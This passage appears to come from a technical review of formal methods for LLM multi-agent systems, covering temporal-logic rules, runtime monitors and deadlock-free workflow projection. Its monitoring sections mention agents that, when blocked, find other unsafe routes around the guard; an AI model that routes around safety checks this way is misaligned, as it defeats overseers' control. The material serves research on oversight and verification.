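For concurrent programs, Qadeer and Rehof proposed limiting the number of context switches, the points at which one thread stops and another continues. This makes reachability decidable even with unlimited stacks. The check misses errors that need more switches, but many concurrency errors need only a few. The lost expiry check in the password-reset example needs two, from the reviewer to the coder and back. Message queues can be bounded in a similar way. A checker that limits each queue to h messages finds every missing reaction that can occur within that limit.

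Restricting the kind of memory can also keep reachability decidable. *PVASS Reachability is Decidable* (2025) proves this for a stack combined with counters that the controller can raise and lower but cannot test for zero. An agent could use such counters to count its open requests, for example. The result is mainly theoretical, since even without the stack the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials.

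Weaker memory can make an agent much slower. Viriyasuthee compared how agents handle a set of N results in which each depends on all the earlier ones. An agent that can retrieve its past results looks up N(N − 1)/2 dependencies, or 190 for twenty results. An agent with only a stack and responses of fixed size has to recompute earlier results each time it needs them, which takes at least 2ᴺ⁻¹ operations, or 524,288 for twenty results. A store with room for twenty results would avoid the recomputation and still leave the agent in the regular class, so a designer who knows the size of the job in advance can have both speed and decidability.

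## Temporal-logic rules for orchestrators, and monitors that check them

An automaton describes which runs an orchestrator permits, but a checker also needs rules that define which of those runs are wrong. In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) wrote such rules in temporal logic for a general model of an orchestrator and the tasks it hands out. They based the model on two common protocols. Agents call tools through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) and delegate work to one another through Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Researchers usually analyse the protocols separately, but some faults appear only when a system uses both. For instance, an agent without access to a sensitive tool can send an innocent-sounding task over A2A to an agent that has access and will call the tool over MCP.

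### The host agent and its tasks

The orchestrator in this framework is called the host agent and is defined as H = (A, E, T, R, C, O, Cₗ, Sₕ). A is the set of agents, E the set of all outside entities (agents and tools), and T the set of possible user tasks. R is a registry of what each outside entity can do. C is the core that interprets the user's request, O the part that splits and schedules the work, and Cₗ the layer that sends and receives messages. Sₕ is the set of states.

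Suppose a user asks a financial planner to create a budget and invest $1,000. The core works out what the user wants, and the host agent looks up suitable agents in the registry. A language model then draws up a graph of sub-tasks, with arrows showing which sub-tasks must wait for others. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment. The graph has no cycles, so no sub-task can end up waiting for itself. The host agent then combines the results and replies to the user.

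The task-lifecycle model follows a single sub-task through eleven states:

| State | Situation of the sub-task | Usual next states |
|---|---|---|
| CREATED | In the graph, not yet started | AWAITING DEPENDENCY, READY |
| AWAITING DEPENDENCY | Waiting for other sub-tasks | READY |
| READY | Free to start | DISPATCHING, IN PROGRESS |
| DISPATCHING | On its way to an outside agent or tool | IN PROGRESS |
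| IN PROGRESS | Running | COMPLETED, FAILED |
| FAILED | The latest attempt failed | RETRY SCHEDULED, FALLBACK SELECTED, ERROR |
| RETRY SCHEDULED | Waiting for another attempt | DISPATCHING |
| FALLBACK SELECTED | Assigned to a substitute | DISPATCHING, FAILED |
| COMPLETED, ERROR, CANCELED | Ended | None |

A user or an outside agent can also cancel a sub-task at various points.

The paper's second version lists 16 rules for the host agent and 14 for the lifecycle, while the first version had 17 and 14. Most use computation tree logic, which treats the possible futures as a branching tree. In this logic, A means "on every path", E means "on some path" and X means "in the next state". AG p therefore states that p holds in every reachable state, and AF p that every path eventually reaches a state where p holds. In plain words, four of the host agent's rules are:

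- AG(*request* → AF *response*): every user request eventually gets a response.
- AG(*call to an entity* → *entity validated*): the host agent never calls an outside agent or tool that has not passed validation.
- AG(*sub-task starts* → *all sub-tasks before it are complete*): the transaction agent never invests before the planning agent has calculated the risk.
- AG(*response* → *every sub-task has started*): the host agent does not reply before it has handed out all the work.

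The last rule requires only that the sub-tasks have started, so the lead agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues observed submitting results before their peers replied would have satisfied it. Another rule, EF *response*, is described as meaning that it is always possible to reach a state in which the host agent replies. The formula means only that some path from the start leads to a reply. "Always possible" would be AG EF *response*, which requires that a reply be reachable from every state the system can enter.

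Allegrini and colleagues do not report checking any of the rules on a running system. In their case study, they argue that particular rules protect particular components, and they leave deriving models from real code to future work. They also assume that the validation module works correctly. A proof of the validation rule would therefore show that the host agent calls only entities marked as valid, but it would not show that those entities are safe.

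The paper presents one rule, that every A2A call eventually receives a response, as both a property and an assumption, so the rule's role is unclear. One of the faults the framework should detect is circular delegation, in which agent A delegates a task to agent B and B delegates it back to A. Both calls then stay open forever. A modeller will find this deadlock by checking the rule, but not if the model already assumes that every call receives a response.

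### A task that never finishes

The first lifecycle rule requires every sub-task to end eventually:

AG(CREATED → AF(COMPLETED or ERROR or CANCELED)).

One might paraphrase this as "every delegated task eventually completes or fails", but "fails" must then mean ERROR and not FAILED. The following trace shows why:

CREATED → READY → DISPATCHING → IN PROGRESS → FAILED → RETRY SCHEDULED → DISPATCHING → IN PROGRESS → FAILED → RETRY SCHEDULED → …

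This sub-task retries forever. It enters FAILED repeatedly, so the trace would satisfy a rule that required only COMPLETED or FAILED, but it violates the rule as written. The trace satisfies the other thirteen lifecycle rules, because they permit a retry after a failure and require a new dispatch whenever the retry policy permits one. Termination therefore doesn't follow from those thirteen rules, and the designer has to build it into the retry policy.

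The usual repair is to add a limit k and a counter r that starts at 0. A sub-task may move from FAILED to RETRY SCHEDULED only if r is less than k, and each such move raises r by one. With k = 3, the sub-task makes at most four attempts before it must go to a substitute or to ERROR. The limit has to apply before the sub-task enters RETRY SCHEDULED, because otherwise a sub-task with no retries left could stay there indefinitely.

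A retry cap alone does not guarantee termination, since a sub-task can also cycle through substitutes. If the host agent may select at most m substitutes and each gets k retries, the sub-task gets at most (m + 1)(k + 1) attempts, or 12 for m = 2 and k = 3. Each dispatch and each attempt also needs a time limit, or the sub-task can remain IN PROGRESS forever. If a sub-task ends in ERROR or CANCELED, the host agent must cancel the sub-tasks that depend on it, because they would otherwise stay in AWAITING DEPENDENCY.

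With these four measures, every sub-task ends. Each return to FAILED uses up one of finitely many retries or substitutes, so sub-tasks without dependencies end. Sub-tasks that depend only on those then end too, and so on through the whole dependency graph, because it has no cycles.

The proof covers termination but not success. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.6 (an invented figure), all four attempts would fail in 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% of cases. Retries can also do harm. If the transaction agent invests the $1,000 but its confirmation arrives after the time limit, the host agent marks the sub-task as FAILED and tries again. The user then invests twice, even though all fourteen lifecycle rules hold, because the model has no state for work that is done but unconfirmed. Payment systems commonly prevent such duplicates by attaching a unique number to each order, so the receiver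 can ignore repeats.

### The language model as an oracle

*AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) treats the language model as a nondeterministic oracle, a component that may return any permitted output, in order to apply rules like these to running agents. The program around the model is a finite-state machine. Small additions to that program record each memory access, tool call and message to a person, and an abstraction maps each recorded event to one of about 120 states. Each state's name combines a category, an operation and a resource, such as "tool, write, database".

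The rules come from a library of 23 templates in linear temporal logic: six for memory, seven for tool calls, five for MCP and other add-on skills, and five for dealings with people. One template restricts the agent to a list of permitted tools, and another forbids sending an email after deleting data. To check a finished run, the program builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that break a rule, then runs it on the recorded trace. If the automaton accepts the trace, the trace is a counterexample to the rule.

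The paper calls this model checking, but its evaluation covers only recorded runs. Even if a run passes, the same agent might break the rule next time. Checking every choice the oracle could make would show whether that is possible, but it would require a complete model of the program around the language model.

*AgentVerify* uses 15 synthetic test scenarios, each with a violation and a harmless counterpart. An agent based on GPT-4-turbo took between 8 and 42 steps per scenario. In the harder scenarios, no single step breaks a rule. For example, the agent reads a file, transforms the data and then emails it out. The trace checker's accuracy was 86.67% (13 of 15 scenarios), compared with 80% (12 of 15) for a baseline that checked contracts and 46.67% (7 of 15) for a monitor without temporal logic.

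These results are weak evidence. The lead over contracts is one scenario, and Fang, an independent researcher, has not yet published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias. A fourth method, in which a neural verifier judged the outputs directly, scored only 13.33%, and Fang concludes that such verification is currently intractable. But random guessing between "violation" and "no violation" would score about 50%, so a faulty baseline is the more likely explanation. Checking a trace against a formula is an exact calculation, so the trace checker's two errors presumably come from the formulas, the labels, or the mapping of events to states.

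The templates themselves can be wrong. The one meant to ensure that a person confirms critical actions reads

G(*critical action* → F[1,k] *confirmation*),

where F[1,k] means "within the next k steps". An agent that deletes a database and obtains confirmation two steps later satisfies this rule, unless "critical action" stands for the request and not for the deletion itself. A rule that demands confirmation first would be G(*critical action* → *confirmed*), with *confirmed* becoming true only when the person agrees.

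### What agents could do and what they will do

Researchers had extended temporal logic to groups of agents long before language models. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman set out in 2002, can express what a group is able to bring about. In the password-reset example, the formula

⟨⟨coder, reviewer⟩⟩ G ¬*unapproved version live*

states that the coder and the reviewer have a joint strategy that keeps unapproved versions from going live, whatever the planner does.

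MCMAS, a model checker from Imperial College London, tests such formulas. The user describes each agent by a finite list of local states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for its next state. MCMAS can also check statements about knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one. For example, the reviewer knows that the tests passed only if they passed in every reachable state that fits what the reviewer has observed.

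These descriptions are hard to write for a language model because its local state is its whole context. A modeller can again use a few abstract states, but must then decide which contexts count as looking the same. Also, when agents have incomplete information and their strategies may depend on an unlimited history, no algorithm can decide every ATL formula.

A greater difficulty is that ATL describes what agents can do, so a proof that the coder and the reviewer have a safe strategy does not show that two language models will follow it. In classical applications, the designer can program the strategy into the agents, but a developer who writes it into a prompt still has to test whether the model complies.

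### Which violations a monitor can detect

A monitor checks the events of a run against a rule as they occur. It needs no model of the agents, so it avoids the difficulties above, but it has access only to the events so far. These are enough to detect any violation of a safety property, because every violation shows up in a finite trace, known as a bad prefix. In the password-reset example, the monitor can report a violation as soon as an unapproved version goes live. It cannot confirm that an ongoing run is safe, because the next event could break the rule.

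A monitor can confirm a simple liveness property such as F *answer* when the answer arrives, but can never refute the property.

A monitor can never reach a verdict on the rule G(*request* → F *answer*), which says that every request eventually receives an answer. After any finite trace, the rule could still hold, if all open requests are answered and no new ones follow, or fail, if a new request is never answered. Researchers call such a property non-monitorable. The endless retry is similar, because even after 500 retries the sub-task could still complete on the next attempt. But "at most three retries" is a safety property, so a monitor can report the fourth retry as soon as it occurs.

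A deadline also turns the rule about answers into a safety property. "Every request receives an answer within k steps" is a safety property because k steps without an answer form a bad prefix. The monitor in *AgentVerify* creates a token for each request that records the expected reply and a deadline. At every event, it removes the tokens whose replies have arrived and raises an alarm for those that have expired. If a request comes at step 4 and k is 10, the monitor raises an alarm if no answer has arrived by step 14. An answer at step 15 would have satisfied the original rule, so the designer has to choose a k that balances false alarms against delay in detecting missing answers.

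The deadline also needs a clock. If it counts only the agents' own events, a deadlock in which every agent stops producing events will never trigger the alarm. Deadlines are needed outside software too. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis, 2026) gives the example of a formal debate, where without time limits there is no practical way to tell whether a participant has taken its turn.

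A monitor prevents harm only if it can stop an action before it takes effect. For example, a log of tool calls can record that an agent deleted a database, but preventing the deletion requires a check before the call runs. Dantas and colleagues consider run-time monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents and cite a study in which it cut a household agent's unsafe actions by 65.37%. But most of the guarantees they found cover only single steps or short sequences.

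Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. In one study of agents that handle transactions, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and caution that the finding comes from a single study.

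### A monitor for negotiating agents

A2A specifies how agents exchange messages but does not require their negotiations to be fair or efficient. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose placing a program between the agents to check each message before delivery. If a message breaks a firm rule, the program returns it to the sender with an error. If it breaks no firm rule but looks like a mistake, such as an offer worse for the sender than its previous one, the program flags it and delivers it. The program also logs every message and verdict.

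The rules depend on the type of negotiation. For bargaining, the turn number must rise by one with each offer, the deadline can't change, and no agent may make two concessions in a row without stating a reason. For a sealed-bid auction, nobody except the auctioneer may receive a bid before bidding closes. Each bidder also sends a hash, a short code computed from the bid and a random number, which later shows that the bid has not changed. These rules are all safety properties.

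One bargaining rule is too strict as written. Each offer states the share of an item that the sender wants, and the two agents' latest shares may not add up to more than 1. This suits a final agreement, but during bargaining it prevents the agents from making conflicting demands. If the first agent asks for 0.7 and the second asks for 0.5, the sum is 1.2, so the program would have to reject the counter-offer. The second agent could ask for no more than the remaining 0.3.

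In the bargaining experiment, two agents divided 100 units each of items A and B. In the basic version, the first agent values A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the second has the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred item yields a total value of 200 + 200 = 400. Splitting both items equally yields 150 + 150 = 300, or 75% of the maximum. This percentage is the deal's efficiency. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials in each condition with two open models:

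| Model | Condition | Agreement reached | Mean efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | 90% | 0.753 | 0.102 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 0.758 | 0.152 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 0.782 | 0.083 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93.3% | 0.761 | 0.093 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 0.835 | 0.066 |
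| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 0.828 | 0.058 |

The fixed format brought agreement to 100% in both models, with or without checks. Albayaydh and Zhao consider the smaller spread of outcomes the clearest effect of the checks. The variance fell by a factor of about 3.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, which would be unlikely by chance, but by only 1.3 for Llama 4 Scout, which could easily be chance with 30 trials per condition. The checks hardly changed the mean efficiency. This is expected, since rules about turns and deadlines do not help an agent discover what the other side values.

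In the auction, three bidders valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is always a best strategy. With each model, the bidder who valued the item at 90 won all 30 auctions. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 for that bidder every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. These deviations lost the bidder nothing here, because even a bid of 75 beats a rival who bids 65. No message check could have detected them, because the program has access to the bids but not to the private values. All the auctions ran with the checks on, so the results don't show what the checks contributed.

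In a third task, three agents had to agree on how to divide five jobs. They succeeded in 1 of 24 trials before the researchers ran out of model calls, and a programming error had given all conditions the same instructions. Albayaydh and Zhao report this as a failed experiment. Both language models are also small and well behind the leading models of 2026, so the figures are weak evidence of how current agents negotiate.

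### Estimating risk before a violation

An ordinary monitor reacts when an agent breaks a rule or is about to. Pro2Guard aims to intervene earlier by estimating which states a run is likely to reach. It maps recorded runs to abstract states and learns a Markov chain from them. The simplest estimate of the probability of moving from one state to another is the share of recorded visits to the first that led directly to the second. If 4 of 200 visits to "review requested" led directly to "live without approval", the estimate is 2%.

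During a new run, the system determines the current state and computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe one, using the same kind of equations as for the unconfirmed booking. If this probability exceeds a threshold the user has set, the system intervenes, for example by stopping the agent or telling it to reconsider. A lower threshold prevents more violations but interrupts more harmless runs.

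This method depends on representative traces, though it needs no list of every possible behaviour. If none of 300 recorded visits to a state led directly to an unsafe one, the estimated probability of that transition is zero. The true probability could still be about 1%, since 3/300 is the approximate upper limit of a 95% confidence interval when the visits are independent. A new language model, a changed prompt or an attacker can also produce behaviour that the old traces do not contain. So can the interventions, because an agent that cannot take its usual route tries another, and traces collected without the guard do not show which one.

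### From text to formulas and propositions

Every method in this section depends on translating a requirement into a formula. Fang's program does this by matching keywords to the 23 templates, with "never" indicating a prohibition and "eventually" a liveness property. It assigned 20 of 23 test requirements to the right category. All its formulas passed the paper's validity checks, but these cover properties such as balanced parentheses and nesting depth, not meaning.

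Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, used language models to translate plans in plain English into input for NuSMV, a model checker, and each plan's goal into a formula. NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. With GPT-5 as the translator, the verdict was correct in 95.89% of the cases that NuSMV could process. NuSMV could not process 6.87% of the translations, and counting those as errors lowers the figure to about 89%. When GPT-5 judged the plans without NuSMV, it was right in 99.59% of cases and took a third of the time.

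A formal proof improves on a direct judgement only if the model faithfully represents the plan. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, so NuSMV had proved something about a different plan.

Kouvaras and colleagues also use language models to write rules, but they use a conventional program for monitoring because consulting a language model about every event would be too slow and expensive. Their rules specify when an event starts or ends a condition, such as an agent's permission to speak, and the condition persists until another event changes it. They report that the generated rules predict such conditions accurately. To estimate how much work it would take to correct the rules, they measure how far the rules differ from versions written by experts.

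Even with a correct formula, a monitor can give the wrong result if events are mapped incorrectly to the formula's propositions. A program can reliably determine whether an agent called a tool. But two of Fang's templates use the propositions "contains personal data" and "the response is deceptive", which require a judgement about what a text means. If another language model makes that judgement, its errors carry over to the monitor's results.

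Programs can also extract simpler propositions incorrectly. In the bargaining study, the program that read the free conversations recognised an agreement only if "ACCEPT" stood on its own line. Albayaydh and Zhao read the three conversations it had counted as failures and found clear agreements in two, which raises the rate of agreement from 90% to about 97%. In the auction, their program at first took the first number in a reply as the bid, even when that number only labelled a reasoning step. This error made Llama 4 Scout appear to bid untruthfully until they corrected it. A fixed message format avoids such errors for facts like "accepted" or "bid 90", because the agent has to state them in a separate field.

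## Message sequence charts and agent programs free of deadlock by construction

A monitor can only stop coordination errors that the agents are already making. Another approach is to write one description of the whole interaction and have a program derive each agent's code from it, a step called projection. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) define a small language for such descriptions and prove that projecting any workflow written in it produces code free of deadlock, so nobody has to search for deadlocks afterwards. Their open-source Python tool, ZipperGen, performs the projection and runs the agents.

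### Charts and workflows

A message sequence chart (MSC) is a diagram of a single run. Each agent has a vertical line, called its lifeline, that shows its events in order from top to bottom, and an arrow between two lifelines represents a message. Engineers use these charts to specify communication protocols, and the International Telecommunication Union maintains a standard for them. A chart only partly orders the events. Each agent's events happen in sequence, and a message must be sent before it is received. If no chain of these constraints connects two events, they can happen in either order, so one chart can cover thousands of interleavings.

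A chart is a tuple M = (w_A) with one word w_A for each agent A, where a word is a sequence of sends, receives, local actions and decisions. A separate queue runs from each agent to every other agent and delivers messages in the order they were sent, so the third receive from a queue matches the third send to it. The tuple is an MSC if every receive has a matching send, the sent and received values have the same types, and no event precedes itself through a chain of other events. It is complete if every send also has a matching receive.

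A workflow describes a set of charts, one for each way the run can go. Apart from the empty workflow, the language has five constructs:

| Construct | Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Message | msg A(x) → B(y) | A sends the values x, and B stores them in y |
| Action | act A: y = f(x) | A computes y from x on its own |
| Sequence | P₁; P₂ | Each agent does its part of P₁, then its part of P₂ |
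| Owned conditional | if c@B then P₁ else P₂ | B evaluates the condition c and picks the branch |
| Owned loop | while c@B do P₁ exit P₂ | Before each round, B decides whether P₁ runs again or P₂ ends the loop |

An action can be a call to a language model, a tool or an ordinary function, or a task for a person. The theory treats each action as opaque. It records that the action happens and the types of its inputs and outputs, but not how it produces the outputs.

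Each decision has exactly one owner because two agents making the same decision could choose differently. Suppose a planner and a reviewer could both decide whether a plan needs a review. If the planner decides that it doesn't and the reviewer decides that it does, the reviewer waits for a plan that never arrives. The user and server in Brand and Zafiropulo's example blocked each other in a similar way. An owner's condition may use only variables that the owner itself holds, so the owner can decide without asking another agent.

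The main example has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator:

1. The planner writes a plan and decides whether it needs a review.
2. If it does, the planner sends the plan to the reviewer, who sends a critique to the orchestrator. Otherwise, the planner records that it skipped the review.
3. In both cases, the planner then sends the plan to the executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the orchestrator.
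4. The orchestrator writes a summary from the critique and the result. Its critique variable starts out as "no review".

In a sequence, each agent can move on to the next step once it has finished its own part of the current one, without waiting for the other agents to finish theirs. Once the planner has sent the plan to the reviewer in step 2, it can message the executor immediately. The review and the execution can therefore overlap, so the critique can influence the summary but can't stop a bad plan from being executed. A designer who wants approval before execution has to add a message from the reviewer to the executor, and the projection will preserve that order.

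### Why the agents need extra messages

The simplest way to run this workflow is polling, in which each agent repeatedly checks its incoming queues and processes the first message it finds. Suppose the plan needs a review, in which case the workflow requires the orchestrator to receive the critique before the result. If the executor finishes before the reviewer has opened the plan, the result arrives first and a polling orchestrator processes it. No later step can correct the order, so the run can never become one that the workflow permits.

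After receiving the result, the orchestrator can either wait for a critique or proceed without one. If it waits when the planner has skipped the review, it waits forever. If it proceeds while a review is under way, it reports "no review" and ignores the critique that arrives later. The correct choice depends on which branch the planner took, but no message in the workflow carries that information.

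Bollig and colleagues use a second workflow to show that interpreting the existing messages more cleverly would not help in general. In each round of a loop, agent A tosses a coin and agent B takes one step. The loop continues as long as A's latest toss was heads. Only A sees the coin and neither agent sends the other anything, so any correct implementation must add a signal from A in every round to tell B whether to take another step. If the loop runs twice, A sends "true", "true" and "false", and B takes a step after each "true".

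### Projection step by step

The projection adds these signals automatically. It first computes participation sets, which list the agents that appear in each part of the workflow. The participation set of a message contains its sender and recipient, and that of an action contains the agent that performs it. For a conditional owned by B, it is

ℒ(if c@B then P₁ else P₂) = {B} ∪ ℒ(P₁) ∪ ℒ(P₂),

and the rule for loops is the same. The owner must announce its decision to everyone in this set except itself. In the review example, the planner, the reviewer and the orchestrator appear in one branch and only the planner in the other, so the planner announces its decision to the reviewer and the orchestrator. The executor appears in neither branch and receives no announcement.

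The projection then goes through the workflow once for each agent. A message becomes a send in the sender's program and a receive in the recipient's, and it leaves no trace in anyone else's. An action stays only with the agent that performs it. At a decision, the owner keeps the original condition, sends "true" or "false" to each recipient in a fixed order, and continues with its own part of the chosen branch. Each recipient waits for this control message and then does its own part of the same branch. The four resulting programs are:

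| Agent | Local program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Write the plan and decide on a review. If yes, send "true" to the reviewer and the orchestrator, then the plan to the reviewer. If no, send "false" to both and record the skipped review. In either case, send the plan to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the planner's decision. If it is "true", receive the plan, review it and send the critique to the orchestrator. |
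| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the planner's decision. If it is "true", receive the critique. Then receive the result and write the summary. |

If a result from the executor arrives early, it now stays in its queue until the orchestrator's program reaches the step that receives it. The queue from the planner to the reviewer carries both a decision and a plan, so each control message also has a tag reserved for control messages.

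The total size of the generated programs grows only linearly with the number of agents, unlike the number of joint states. If n is the number of agents and |P| the number of nodes in the workflow, each node adds at most one node to each agent's program, and each decision adds at most two rounds of n − 1 announcements. The total is at most n|P| + 2(n − 1)|P|, which is O(n|P|). The review workflow has 17 nodes, counting its ten statements and the seven joins between them, so the programs for its four agents have at most 68 + 102 = 170 nodes in total. This limit applies to the length of the programs, while the number of control messages in a run also depends on how often the loops repeat.

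### The theorem and its proof

Let W be the set of complete charts that the workflow describes, and D the set of complete charts that the projected programs can produce. The function erase removes the control messages from a chart. The correctness theorem has two parts:

1. For every chart M in W, there is a chart M̂ in D with erase(M̂) = M.
2. For every chart M̂ in D, erase(M̂) is in W.

The projected agents can therefore carry out every run that the workflow permits, and they complete no others.

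Freedom from deadlock is a separate condition on unfinished runs. A set of local programs is deadlock-free if every partial chart they can produce can be extended to a complete chart in D. The polling orchestrator violates this condition because its mistake produces a partial chart that cannot be extended this way.

An informal argument shows why projected programs satisfy the condition. We can list the workflow's steps in order, following the branches taken so far, and look at the earliest step that some agent has not finished. The agents involved in that step have finished all their earlier steps, so they have reached it. If the step is an action, the agent can perform it. If it is a message, the sender can send it because the queues have no size limit, and the recipient can then take it because no older message is left in that queue. So some agent can always make progress, even if others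 are far ahead.

The formal proof handles the same difficulty with Bollig and colleagues' Zipper lemma. In a sequence P₁; P₂, some agents may start P₂ while others are still working on P₁. According to the lemma, the slower agents can always complete P₁ in a way that fits the work already done on P₂. No algorithm can decide whether arbitrary agents with unlimited queues can deadlock, but none is needed here because the proof covers every program that the projection can generate.

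The researchers also checked all their results in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof, so an error in the proofs is very unlikely. The Lean proofs cover the mathematical definitions but not the Python code, although ZipperGen's internal structure follows the definitions closely. They also don't show that the software running the agents gives each one its turn.

### Two models that discuss a diagnosis

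In a longer example, two language models examine a patient's notes and decide whether a diagnosis such as sepsis applies. Each first assesses the notes without seeing the other's assessment. The second model sends its verdict to the first, which checks whether the two verdicts agree. If they differ, the models exchange verdicts and reasons, both reconsider, and the first model checks again. The first model controls the loop and signals to the second before each round whether to continue. The user takes no part in the loop and waits for the result.

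A discussion of r rounds needs 2 + 2r calls to language models, 4 + 3r ordinary messages and r + 1 control messages. Three rounds therefore need 8 calls, 13 ordinary messages and 4 control messages. A counter ends the loop after a set number of rounds, and if the models' verdicts still differ, the workflow returns "unknown". Without the counter, the loop might never end, because both models revise their verdicts at the same time and could swap verdicts in every round.

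Deadlock-freedom ensures that neither model waits for a message that the other will never send. It does not affect whether the diagnosis is right, and two models prone to the same error may agree on a wrong one in the first round. Bollig and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and report no medical results. The example in the early alpha release of ZipperGen, a *Python DSL and runtime for structured multi-agent coordination*, uses simulated model replies unless the user connects a real model.

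### Workflows written at run time

When a developer doesn't know in advance how to divide a task, ZipperGen can have a language model write the workflow during the run. The model receives a description of the task, the input values, the available workers and actions, and the rules of the workflow language. ZipperGen checks the syntax and types of the proposed workflow, then projects it and runs it. By default, the model may only write a straight sequence of the supplied actions, unless the developer permits conditionals, loops or new actions.

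To write correct code for each agent, the model would have to match every send with a receive in every branch. Here it only has to write one valid global workflow, and the projection produces agent programs that can't deadlock. The new workflow can't access the agents or variables of the workflow that called it, but its actions can affect the outside world, for instance by changing a database.

Bollig and colleagues tested this on the expression (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3/(3 − x), which the model had to distribute over three calculator agents. With x = 2 the answer is −7. With x = 3 the last term divides by zero, and the instructions defined the value of the whole expression as 0 in that case. Each model had five runs with each value of x and up to eight attempts per run to write a valid workflow:

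| Model | Valid at first attempt | Valid within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

All 28 valid workflows ran to the end, but six gave the wrong answer. In each of these, the model had replaced only the division by 0 instead of the whole expression, which gives −10. All of GPT-4.1's errors therefore occurred with x = 3, where it was right in only one of five runs. The model that was best at writing valid workflows was not the best at writing correct ones. The test is very small and newer models have overtaken all six models tested, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current models would succeed.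 But they show that the validity check and the proof do not rule out such errors.

### When a model call goes wrong

The theory assumes that every action eventually returns a value of the right type. If the reviewer's action never returns, because a person has forgotten the task or a server has stopped responding, the orchestrator waits forever for the critique. This run looks like a deadlock to the user, but it is still free of deadlock by the formal definition because it is the beginning of a chart in which the review finishes.

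Bollig and colleagues leave non-returning calls to future work and expect that timeouts will be essential. The effect of a timeout depends on where the designer puts it. If the action itself times out after an hour and returns "no critique available", that value has the right type and the guarantee still applies. If instead the orchestrator stops waiting, the reviewer is not notified and may send the critique later. In a workflow that repeats, the orchestrator would then mistake the first round's critique for the second's, because the queue delivers the older message first. ZipperGen's website lists run-time guards against stale messages, but claims deadlock-freedom only for the coordination layer.

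Malformed output causes a similar problem. The planner's program needs a Boolean value for "needs review", and a language model might return "probably, if time permits". The harness can ask again, but these retries need a limit, as do those for failed sub-tasks. Once the limit is reached, the program should return a default value, because stopping with an error would leave the other agents waiting indefinitely. The default has to be cautious, so in this case it should mark the plan as needing review.

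A false value passes every check if it has the right type. If the planner wrongly decides that a dangerous plan needs no review, the agents follow the workflow correctly and skip the review. The workflow shows who made this decision, so a designer can assign it to a person or to a fixed rule, such as "every plan that spends money needs a review". A fixed rule can still give the wrong result if its inputs are wrong, and a language model may have supplied those inputs.

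The correctness theorem covers only finite runs, so it also assumes that every owner eventually ends its loop. The deadlock-freedom proof doesn't establish this, because the theory treats the outcome of each condition as a nondeterministic choice and never evaluates the condition. Even a loop that continues while 1 = 1 counts as deadlock-free, since the theory includes a chart in which the owner leaves it. The designer therefore has to add a counter to ensure that a loop ends. In the diagnosis example, the limit on rounds comes from the code that increases the counter, not from the projection.

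### Session types and choreographies

Multiparty session types are an older way to derive local descriptions from a global one. A session type specifies the order of messages in a conversation and the types of their contents, and a type checker confirms that each participant's program follows its part. In the standard method, projection works only if the local parts are mergeable, meaning that a participant behaves consistently across every branch of a decision it doesn't learn of.

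Without control messages, the review workflow fails this condition. The orchestrator receives its first message from the reviewer in one branch and from the executor in the other, so its two parts can't be merged. A designer using session types would have to notice this and add an announcement by hand. ZipperGen adds one in every case, which makes projection possible for every workflow but sometimes sends unnecessary messages, because an agent that behaves identically in both branches still receives the announcement.

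Session types guarantee correct communication between conventional programs, and Scribble is a well-known practical protocol language for them. They require every participant to be a program that a type checker can examine, which a language model is not. ZipperGen avoids this problem because the generated program controls when messages are sent and received, and the model only supplies values.

Choreographic programming also starts from a single global program, called a choreography. In an example from *Mech* (Qin, Peressotti and Montesi, 2026), a shop decides whether a customer should pay, receive a reimbursement or do neither. The shop sends the customer one of three labels, and the projection merges the customer's three possible parts into one program that waits for the label. The programmer writes these labels only where a participant's behaviour depends on the choice, and a third party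 can relay the choice.

*Mech* proves, in more than 40,000 lines of Lean 4, that the projected programs behave exactly as the choreography does and never deadlock. The proof also covers choices that depend on which message arrives first. In one example, a doctor reacts at once if the X-ray arrives before the blood test, and otherwise postpones the decision. ZipperGen has no construct for this because each agent receives its messages in a fixed order, which Bollig and colleagues plan to relax.

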